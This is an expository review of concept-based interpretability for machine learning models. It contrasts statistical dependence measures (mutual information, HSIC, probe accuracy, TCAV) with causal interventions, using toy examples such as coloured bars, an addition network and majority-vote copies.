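# Statistical Dependence and Causal Influence of Concepts in Interpretable Models

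## What does it mean for a concept to matter to a prediction?

Concept-based interpretability research explains a machine learning model's predictions through concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "striped", "noun" or "has a bone spur". For example, an explanation might be that an image classifier answered "cardinal" because the bird has red plumage. The evidence for such an explanation can be a statistical dependence between the concept and the model's output, which means that knowing one changes the odds of the other. It can also be a causal influence, which means that the output changes when somebody changes the concept and holds a stated set of other things fixed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that interpretability papers often find a dependence and describe it in causal terms.

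A network's predictions can be statistically dependent on a concept that has no causal influence on them. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using a biased dataset in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. If both kinds of bar are equally common and the network classifies them correctly, learning a bar's colour removes about 0.53 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the network's answer (this reduction is the mutual information between colour and answer). But when the researchers flipped the colour of each test bar and kept everything else the same, the answers did not change. With enough training data, the network had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, an earlier method for scoring the importance of concepts, still gave colour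 the highest possible score, 1.0, probably because colour and class were so strongly correlated.

Whether colour "matters" to this network depends on what "matters" means. Colour predicts the output, since a red bar usually goes with the answer "horizontal", but changing the colour has no effect on the output on average over the test images. The network would also have given the same answer for a particular red horizontal bar had that bar been green. Colour therefore has no effect here either on average or on that single image, but the first result does not imply the second, because changing the colour could flip the answers for different images in opposite directions and still have an average effect of zero.

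### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, and each of the three claims about colour belongs to a different level. Association concerns how seeing X changes the probability of Y, written P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens to Y when somebody sets X from outside, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what Y would have been in this same case had X been different, given what X and Y actually were. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* pairs these levels with seeing, doing and imagining. For example, whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about doing, while whether the aspirin I took stopped my headache is a question about an imagined alternative in which I didn't take it.

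The "do" has an exact meaning in a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by a set of background variables, whose values are determined outside the model, a probability distribution over them, and a set of variables of interest. Each variable of interest has a function that computes its value from other variables. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged.

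Their simplest example has two dice. The background variables are the numbers on the dice, and the model computes their sum X and difference Y. If X = 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Now suppose somebody misreports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, which is do(X = 2). This doesn't change the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6, the same as without the misreport. The sum therefore carries information about the difference but has no effect on it.

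An association can even have the opposite sign from the effect of an intervention. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have.

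Counterfactuals need still more information. To compute one, you keep the background variables at the values they had in the actual case, set X to its other value, and recompute Y. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models to show why experiments alone may not settle the result. Suppose one coin flip decides who gets a treatment and a second, hidden flip affects who recovers. In the first model, the treatment does nothing and patients recover if the hidden coin lands heads. In the second, treated patients recover on heads and untreated patients recover on tails. In a randomised trial, half of each group would recover under either model, so the average effect is zero. But a treated patient who died would also have died without treatment under the first model, and would have survived without it under the second. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model,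 facts from one level are not enough to answer some questions at the level above.

### From concepts to output

For a trained model the causal graph is short:

$$C \to X \to H \to \hat{Y}$$

C stands for the concepts present in a scene or a text, X for the input (pixels or words), H for the representation, meaning the activations inside the network, and Ŷ for the model's output. Goyal and colleagues draw a version of this graph without H and point out that its arrows differ in kind. Anyone who has the model can compute the step from input to output exactly. The arrow from C to X represents the process that put cars, bicycles and evening light into a photograph, and no one has an explicit function for that process. The concepts also have causes that link them to one another (cars and bicycles both turn up on streets). This can produce confounding, where a concept is related to the output because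 of a shared cause or a correlated concept.

"Changing the concept" can therefore mean two things. One is to repaint the bar, which changes the input and everything computed from it. The other is to leave the image alone and overwrite something inside the network. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a work on test datasets for concept-based models, describes both editing the raw input to toggle a concept and correcting a detector that detects dots on unmarked skin by setting its value to 0. The two methods are not guaranteed to give the same answer.

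A network is also easier to rerun than a patient. One can feed it the same input again with a single change and read off what it would have done, so counterfactuals look much more accessible here than in medicine. The catch is knowing that the change touched the concept and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues work through the case of a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- If the activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, which means that one can read it from the activations whether or not the model uses it. The layer need not compute refusal, because an earlier layer may carry something that drives both.
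- If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the tested conditions. That does not make it *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).
- If a particular edit would have turned one harmful answer into a refusal, the claim holds for that one run. Extending it to other prompts takes a structural model.

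### Concept bottleneck models and probes

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models in which a function g turns the input x into a list ĉ of values for named concepts, and a function f turns that list into the answer, so that ŷ = f(g(x)). The paper's knee model estimates ten clinical concepts from an X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and computes arthritis severity from those ten numbers alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, they can overwrite that number, and f recomputes the severity.

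A bottleneck computes the answer from the concept values alone, so overwriting a value can change the answer. Koh and colleagues contrast this design with a network that predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same input. In that network, a concept value may track the answer closely, but overwriting it won't change the answer because the answer isn't computed from it. Even in a bottleneck, the number in the "bone spur" slot may carry information about the input beyond bone spurs, which researchers call leakage.

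Most networks have no concept layer, so researchers look for concepts after training, with a probe. A probe is a small model, usually a classifier, trained to read a concept from the activations of a frozen network. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant b, giving φ(h) = wᵀh + b. In the graph above, a probe adds an arrow from H to the probe's reading, but the network never receives that reading, so no arrow leaves it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2016 to 2019 as the period when probing flourished and produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. It adds that researchers still have to consider carefully what the presence of information can show.

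To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads, we have to edit H and see whether the predictions change. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a case where they did, involving Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the predicted moves shifted to fit the new board.

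A robot model gave the opposite result. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how much of a task remained, and it reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction w by an amount equivalent to completing another fifth of the task. Despite the probe's accuracy, the readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The test used only five demonstrations, with five injections in each, and covered one direction at one layer, so a different edit might have worked.

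### Which concept, and which answer

Studies that ask whether a concept matters often measure relations between different pairs of things. For a photograph of a crow, the true concept is whether this bird has black wings. The label is what the dataset records, which can differ from the truth. Koh and colleagues found the attribute annotations in their bird dataset noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows are annotated as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", including a pale one. The learned concept is the number or vector inside the model that is meant to stand for black wings. Any of these three can be paired with the true answer, which is the bird's species, or with the model's answer, which may be wrong.

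Concept accuracy compares the learned concept with its label, and task accuracy compares the model's answer with the true answer. Neither measures how the model's answer responds to the learned concept, so a model can do well on both even when that response looks odd. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier whose "red plumage" concept is active on every cardinal while the crest drives the prediction.

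They also measured the response directly, in a bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues' design that matched 97.7% of the concept labels on the bird dataset. They set each of the 112 concepts to absent in turn and recorded how far the output moved. Concepts already labeled absent accounted for 58.4% of the total movement. High concept accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which concepts a prediction depends on. The figure does not mean that absent concepts decided most predictions, because the total adds up many movements, some of which may be tiny, and the labels describe species rather than individual birds.

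### Influence on the model and influence in the world

Koh and colleagues state that their interventions concern a concept's value inside the model. They ask how overwriting ĉ changes ŷ, not whether changing c in an actual patient would change y. The two effects can differ, as in their hypothetical example where swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a knee would not cause arthritis, but a bottleneck model can still rely on swelling because swelling predicts the arthritis grade well. Correcting the model's swelling value can then change its prediction and improve its accuracy, even though swelling does not affect the disease. Rountree and colleagues likewise limit their causal claims to the path from concept representations to the model's output.

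Conversely, a concept can affect the outcome but barely affect the model's prediction. Detecting this requires knowing the concept's true effect on the outcome, which is rarely possible with natural data. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating the data themselves. They wrote a structural causal model over concepts such as a job candidate's race and experience, and had a language model write a CV from the resulting values. To make a counterfactual CV, they changed one concept, let the change pass through the causal model with the background factors fixed, and had the CV written again. They could then compare the effect of race they had built into the data with its effect on a model that judged the candidates' qualifications. Models trained on the data could track the built-in effects, but some general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o,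 barely responded to demographic concepts. Toker and colleagues tentatively attribute this to alignment work after the main training. Someone who studied only the data would therefore have overestimated how much race affected GPT-4o's predictions.

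## What do mutual information and other dependence measures tell us?

The 0.53 bits between a bar's colour and the network's answer is a mutual information, and a table with four entries is enough to compute it. The calculation starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know C. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

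$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)$$

If horizontal and vertical bars are equally common and the network always gets the shape right, the proportions are:

| | Answer "horizontal" | Answer "vertical" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before we see the colour, the two answers are equally likely, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Among red bars, 90% get the answer "horizontal", which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Green bars leave the same amount, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

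Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so the colour and the answer each carry 0.53 bits about the other. Influence runs in one direction, so a symmetric measure can't measure it without further assumptions. Mutual information also doesn't show which answer goes with which colour. A network that called most red bars "vertical" would give the same 0.53 bits.

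Researchers often divide by an entropy to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, divide the information between a learned concept and the correct answer by the entropy of the answer, so that 1 means that the concept settles the answer. (They compare this figure with that of the true concept to score leakage.)

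Mutual information can be low even when a concept has a large effect, if the concept is rare, because mutual information can't exceed the concept's entropy. Suppose a hospital's marker appears on 1% of X-rays, and a network predicts "severe" whenever the marker is present. The marker's entropy is 0.08 bits, so its mutual information with the prediction is at most 0.08 bits, even though adding the marker to any other X-ray would make the network output "severe".

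People use I(C; Ŷ), the mutual information between a concept and the model's own output, to claim that predictions do or don't vary with the concept. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires this information to be zero for a protected attribute such as race. Another rule, equalised odds, requires it to be zero among people with the same true outcome; that is, the conditional mutual information must be zero.

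### Conditional mutual information

The conditional mutual information between C and Y given Z is the average amount that C adds for someone who already knows Z:

$$I(C;Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid C,Z)$$

For the bars, let Z be the shape. The shape determines the network's answer, so colour gives no further information about it and the conditional mutual information is 0.

Conditioning can also reveal a dependence. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The first concept alone carries no information about the answer, because half the answers are "yes" with or without it. Given the second concept, the first determines the answer and so carries one bit of information about it. Raskutti and colleagues use this function (XOR) to show that independent features can look irrelevant one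 at a time and still matter together. Changing the first concept always flips the answer, even though I(C; Ŷ) is zero.

But conditioning on the wrong variable can hide an influence. If X affects Y only through M, then X adds no information about Y once we know M, although an intervention on X would still change Y. Similarly, a network's output Ŷ is a function of its activations h, so I(C; Ŷ | h) is zero for every concept C, including those the network depends on most. To look for evidence that a network uses a concept, we should condition on the other inputs, but not on the steps between the concept and the output.

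Conditional relations are also harder to estimate. Raskutti and colleagues ran simulations in which each relevant feature had a near-copy with no effect on the outcome. They found that ordinary correlation identified the copies as relevant. Knockoffs, a selection method designed around conditional independence, did not, but it needed larger samples to identify the relevant features well.

### Completeness

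Designers of concept bottleneck models use conditional information to judge whether their list of concepts is long enough. A set of concepts C is complete for the correct answer Y if

$$I(Y;X\mid C) \approx 0$$

so that someone who knows the concepts would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the full input X. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives the exact version for any representation Z of the input. The condition I(X; Y | Z) = 0 is equivalent to I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y), which means that Z has kept everything in the input that bears on the answer.

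The same quantity limits how much a model can gain from passing a residual R to the final classifier alongside the concepts, as some concept-based models do. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows that I(Y; R | C) can't exceed I(Y; X | C). This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data never increases its mutual information with anything else. If the concepts are complete, the residual adds no information about Y.

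In practice, one can train a classifier to predict the label from the true concept values and measure its accuracy. Parisini and colleagues did this on three synthetic datasets. The classifiers were always right when given all the concepts, but their accuracy fell to between 65.5% and 78.6% when about a third of the concepts were removed. In the simplest dataset, the label is 1 when at least two of three binary concepts are present. If the third concept is removed, the other two determine the label when they agree, but both labels are equally likely when they differ. They differ for about 42% of inputs, so I(Y; X | C) is about 0.42 bits.

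Completeness relates the concepts to the correct answer Y, so a model may ignore some concepts on a complete list. In a concept bottleneck model, replacing Y with the model's output Ŷ doesn't show which concepts the model uses. The classifier computes Ŷ from the learned concepts Ĉ alone, so I(Ŷ; X | Ĉ) is zero whichever of them it uses.

### Correlation and kernel measures

The correlation coefficient is easier to compute than mutual information, but it detects only linear relations. Raskutti and colleagues give the standard example of a normally distributed X and Y = X², where the correlation is zero although X determines Y. The same would be true of a classifier that flags crooked pictures. If tilt is coded as −1 for left, 0 for level and 1 for right, all equally common, and the answer is 1 for "crooked" and 0 otherwise, the correlation between tilt and answer is 0, while the mutual information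 is 0.92 bits.

Kernel measures catch such relations without estimating any probabilities. The best known is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. We score every pair of examples twice, once by their concept values and once by their outputs, and check whether pairs that are alike in one respect tend to be alike in the other. If K and L are the two tables of scores for n examples, and J is the matrix that subtracts row and column averages, then

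$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KJLJ)}{(n-1)^2}$$

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population value is zero only if the variables are independent. Its size is harder to interpret because it depends on the kernel. For the bars, a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones gives 0.16, compared with 0.25 if colour and answer agreed perfectly.

Here are the measures for the three toy cases, next to the effect of changing the concept:

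| | Coloured bars (colour) | Exactly one of two concepts (the first) | Crooked pictures (tilt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the answer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| HSIC with the equal-or-different kernel | 0.16 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Information given the other inputs | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Does changing the concept change the answer? | Never | Always | Only between level and tilted |

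### What a probe's accuracy implies

Besides showing that a concept is decodable, a probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the concept and the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) derives such a bound from the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe assigned to the correct concept value. No predicted probabilities can do better on average than the true ones, so the cross-entropy is at least H(C | h). Therefore

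$$I(C;h) \ge H(C) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

A probe's accuracy alone also gives a lower bound on mutual information. If a binary concept is present half the time and a probe gets it right 90% of the time, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about it, by the same arithmetic as for the bars. These bounds apply to a probe's performance on new data. Low accuracy doesn't show that the activations carry little information about the concept, because the probe may be too weak.

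*Information-Theoretic Probing* concludes that bigger probes are better, because the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound on mutual information. This is right if we want to measure total information, but then it is unclear why we should probe the network at all. By the data processing inequality, the activations can't carry more information about stripes than the pixels.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, get round this by limiting the reader. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(C | h) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach from the activations, and let H_V(C | ∅) be the lowest it can reach without them. The usable information, or V-information, is

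$$I_V(h\to C) = H_V(C\mid\varnothing) - H_V(C\mid h)$$

This quantity is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to R², so the robot probe's R² of 0.95 was a measurement of it.

Their motivating example is an encrypted message. In principle it carries as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost nothing from it. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can't increase mutual information. Network layers can also increase usable information. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1 at random, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe can only guess whether the concept is present, so the linear usable information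 is 0 bits although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer outputs a single number that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, a linear probe there can recover the full bit.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises that usable information, unlike mutual information, has a direction, so Y may be easy to predict from X even when X is hard to predict from Y. This direction concerns prediction and doesn't show whether either variable causes the other. Usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family, whereas the network's later layers are one fixed function that may not use the concept at all.

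### Control tasks

A probe has trained parameters, so it may learn a task instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) test for this by probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech and then for random labels. The second test, called a control task, randomly assigns each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. The word keeps that tag wherever it appears, so "the" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

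A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Which layer looked better also depended on the measure, since the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

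Two papers object to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing* calls the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, since in terms of mutual information there is no difference. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. A representation that identifies the word already contains everything the random label depends on. The paper's own method, which reads concepts out of a language model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on a random-label task and so looked the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

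I think the first objection is correct about mutual information, but most people who train probes care about usable information, for which the difficulty of the task for a given probe matters. Given the second objection, a control should probably match the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC (a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for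 Qwen 2.5 7B.

### TCAV

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, starts from a linear classifier and then differentiates the model. For stripes and the class "zebra", the procedure of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, goes as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run them through the network, and record the activations at one layer.
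2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction v is the unit vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
3. For each zebra image x, compute how fast the network's zebra score s rises as the activations h(x) move in the direction v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇s(h(x)) · v.
4. Take the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
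5. Repeat with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores against an intervention. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on images without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores for pictures and captions closely matched the results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect the output most, identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time.

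Kim and colleagues describe TCAV as a perturbation method, and the derivative in step 3 does measure the effect of a tiny edit to the activations. If the network ignores a direction, the derivative along it is zero, even if that direction correlates strongly with the output. The problem is in step 2, where anything that tends to accompany the concept can help separate the two sets of photographs. For example, when Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes using a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, possibly because the CEOs wore suits and ties.

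Even a small error in the concept direction can produce a high TCAV score. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for colour and one for shape, and the model's output for "horizontal" depends only on shape. If most red examples are horizontal, the learned direction might be v = (0.99, 0.14), which is almost pure colour. The derivative along v is then small but positive for every image. TCAV counts how many derivatives are positive, regardless of their size, so colour gets a score of 1.0, as it did for the coloured bars. The significance test won't detect the error if the same correlation tilts the direction in every run.

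TCAV is therefore partly a measure of dependence and partly a test of influence. It measures how the model responds to an edit, but it uses dependence in the example photographs to decide which edit represents the concept. The edit is also very small, and a larger one in the same direction could have a different effect.

### Estimating information from samples

With a finite sample, even an irrelevant concept can appear informative. Suppose there are 200 possible answers with five examples of each, and we assign a binary concept to every example by tossing a coin. Five tosses never split evenly, so the estimated mutual information between the concept and the answer will be about 0.17 bits, though the true value is 0.

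Learned concepts are often continuous numbers, and a common way to estimate mutual information between such variables is the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*. As *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains, the estimator first finds the distance from each example to its kth nearest neighbour, taking both variables into account. It then counts how many examples lie within that distance on the first variable alone, and how many on the second alone. The counts are low when the variables are closely related, because neighbours on one are then also neighbours on the other, and high when the variables are unrelated.

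*Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) gives a version that measures the distance separately for each variable. With N examples and counts n_x and n_y, the estimate in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) is

$$\hat I = \psi(k) - \tfrac{1}{k} - \langle \psi(n_x) + \psi(n_y)\rangle + \psi(N)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets denote an average over the examples. A larger k makes the estimate less noisy but usually more biased, as *MIC* (2008) explains. Duplicate values also cause trouble, because the distance to a neighbour can then be zero. This matters for concepts, since a true concept that is either present or absent consists of nothing but duplicates. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops an estimator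 for such cases.

The same paper cites a result that the bias of KSG shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-1/(d_X+d_Y)}$$

where n is the number of examples and the d's are the dimensions of the two variables. For two single numbers, four times as much data halves this term. For a vector of 16 numbers and a single number, halving it takes 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as much data.

Parisini and colleagues faced this problem with concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector (16 numbers in their experiments). To measure leakage, they would have had to subtract an estimate for a single true value from an estimate for a vector. The two estimates have different biases, so the difference could come from the estimator alone. They compared vectors across models instead.

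Xu and colleagues list the limits of two other neural estimators. CPC's estimates can't exceed the logarithm of its batch size (7 bits for a batch of 128), and NWJ's variance grows at least exponentially with the true value. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) notes that no estimator of mutual information is unbiased for all data. Usable information is easier to estimate if V is simple. For linear predictors with bounded weights and bounded data, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as 1/√N and doesn't explicitly depend on the dimension.

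### When zero information rules out use

A researcher can compute most of these measures from a model's inputs, activations and outputs without editing any of them. Interventions can take much more computation. Parisini and colleagues point out that correcting a bottleneck's concepts one after another takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts and the rule for choosing the next one is complex. The accuracy measured after these corrections also describes the model as a whole, while information measures give a figure for each concept.

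Under the right conditions, a value of zero also rules out some kinds of influence. Raskutti and colleagues prove one such result for randomised data. Suppose that:

- the concept's value is independent of what the output would be under each possible value, as when a coin toss decides it;
- setting the concept to a value gives the same output as observing it at that value;
- every value of interest actually occurs.

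Then I(C; Ŷ) = 0 if and only if P(Ŷ | do(C = c)) is the same for all those values. If someone had repainted each test bar in a colour chosen by coin toss, the mutual information between colour and the network's answer would have been 0 bits instead of 0.53.

This result concerns the overall distribution of answers, so it doesn't exclude effects that cancel out, as they do in the network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. To rule those out, we need conditional mutual information. Let the model compute Ŷ = f(C, R), where R is everything else that f receives, and suppose that every combination of values of C and R has positive probability. Then I(C; Ŷ | R) = 0 if and only if changing C while holding R fixed never changes the output. With R fixed, the output depends only on C, so if it carries no information about C, it must be the same for every value of C.

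For continuous variables, Raskutti and colleagues also require that f be smooth enough in C (absolutely continuous) and that C have positive density across its range even when R is known. The conclusion then holds except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

Real data violate the requirement that C vary independently enough of R more often than they violate the others. For example, suppose a model averages two inputs, f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, that are always equal in the dataset. Once one input is known, the other adds no information about the output, yet changing x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0 moves the output from 0 to 1. The bird dataset of Koh and colleagues has a similar problem, because every bird of a species gets the same concept labels. If two labels agree for all the species, neither can add information once the other is known, so a conditional value of zero would not show that a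 model trained on them ignores either one.

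## How can a concept predict the output without influencing it?

In the coloured-bar experiment of Goyal and colleagues, colour predicts the network's answer only because colour predicts shape. The network always answers with the shape, so I(colour; answer) equals I(colour; shape), and one could compute it from the images without running the network at all. If a share q of the horizontal bars are red, the same share of the vertical bars are green, and both shapes are equally common, then

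$$I(\text{colour};\text{answer}) = 1 - h(q), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

For q = 0.9, this gives the 0.53 bits from the earlier sections. Testing the same network on other images would give 0 bits at q = 0.5, 0.19 bits at q = 0.75 and 0.92 bits at q = 0.99. Recolouring a bar does not change the answer in any of these test sets, so the differences come entirely from the images.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a network on balanced images, where each shape was red as often as green. This network ignored colour too, but its TCAV score for colour was zero, compared with 1.0 for the network trained on biased images. The score therefore seems to have reflected the correlation between colour and shape in the training data. The network trained on biased images learned to ignore colour because shape gave the right answer for every training image, and colour for only 90% of them.

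Goyal and colleagues imagine a dataset of street photographs in which the presence of cars has a correlation of 0.8 with the presence of bicycles, and a bicycle classifier good enough that it doesn't rely on cars. Editing the cars out of the photographs would leave the classifier's output virtually unchanged, but many explanation methods would still list "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle".

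Correlation can even make something with no influence look more important than a real cause. In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023) describe a hypothetical ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the weather and on advertising. The number of people wearing shorts also depends on the weather but doesn't affect sales. In their model, the number of people wearing shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, while advertising has 0.41 bits. An owner who relied on mutual information to increase sales would therefore hand out shorts rather than advertise.

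### Information that nothing reads

A network can also compute a concept, hold it in its activations and never use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that does this by construction. It takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. The weights into its three hidden units are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), so the units hold

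$$u_1 = i+j, \qquad u_2 = i+j+k, \qquad u_3 = k$$

and the output is 0·u₁ + 1·u₂ + 0·u₃. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

A probe that copies u₁ reads i + j without error. The unit is also informative about the output. If the digits are independent and each value from 0 to 9 is equally likely, the output has an entropy of 4.35 bits. Once we know i + j, only k is uncertain, which leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. So u₁ gives about 1.03 bits of information on the output, even though the output weight on u₁ is 0.

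Geiger and colleagues test such units with an interchange intervention. They run the network on another input, copy one activation from that run into the original run, and let the network finish its computation. With (4, 5, 6) as the other input, u₁ is 9. If the network added i and j first and then added k to the result, changing u₁ from 3 to 9 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. But the output stays at 6. Copying u₂ instead would change it to 15.

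The digits do influence the output. Changing i from 1 to 2 raises the output to 7, because u₂ also depends on i. Editing the input would therefore show that the sum of the first two digits affects the output, while editing u₁ would show no effect. Both results are correct, since the first is about the concept and the second is about one unit that represents it.

The hidden layer also contains i + j twice, once as u₁ and once as u₂ − u₃. Linear probes with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1) both recover it perfectly, so probe accuracy can't show which direction affects the output. Shifting the activations along (1, 0, 0) never changes the output, but shifting them along (0, 1, −1) does. An edit like the one to the robot model could fail for this reason even though the network uses the concept.

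### Redundant copies

Suppose a network stores a concept three times and answers by majority vote. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use this as an example of an error-correcting code, in which an encoder sends several copies of a bit and a decoder outputs the majority value. If the bit is a fair coin toss, each of three copies carries 1 bit of information about the output, the most it could carry. But flipping one copy doesn't change the output, because the other two outvote it. Flipping two or all three does.

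In a neural network, the copies might be three neurons that respond to stripes. Unlike u₁ in the addition network, each copy feeds into the answer, and together they determine it. But a researcher who switched them off one at a time would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use stripes.

Records of the network's normal behaviour can't reveal this arrangement. A network that output the first copy and ignored the other two would produce the same records, because the copies always agree. Every dependence measure would therefore give the same result for both networks, but flipping the first copy would change the answer only in the network that outputs it.

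*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a similar pair of systems. X and Y are copies of the same random bit. In one system, Z copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y agree, and a coin toss decides Z when they differ. X and Y never differ unless somebody intervenes, so both systems have the same joint distribution.

### Influence without dependence

A concept can also influence the output without predicting it. The XOR network from the last section outputs "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. If A and B are independent and each is present half the time, A alone carries 0 bits of information about the output, but changing A always flips the output. The average effect of changing A is also zero, because half the flips are to "yes" and half are to "no".

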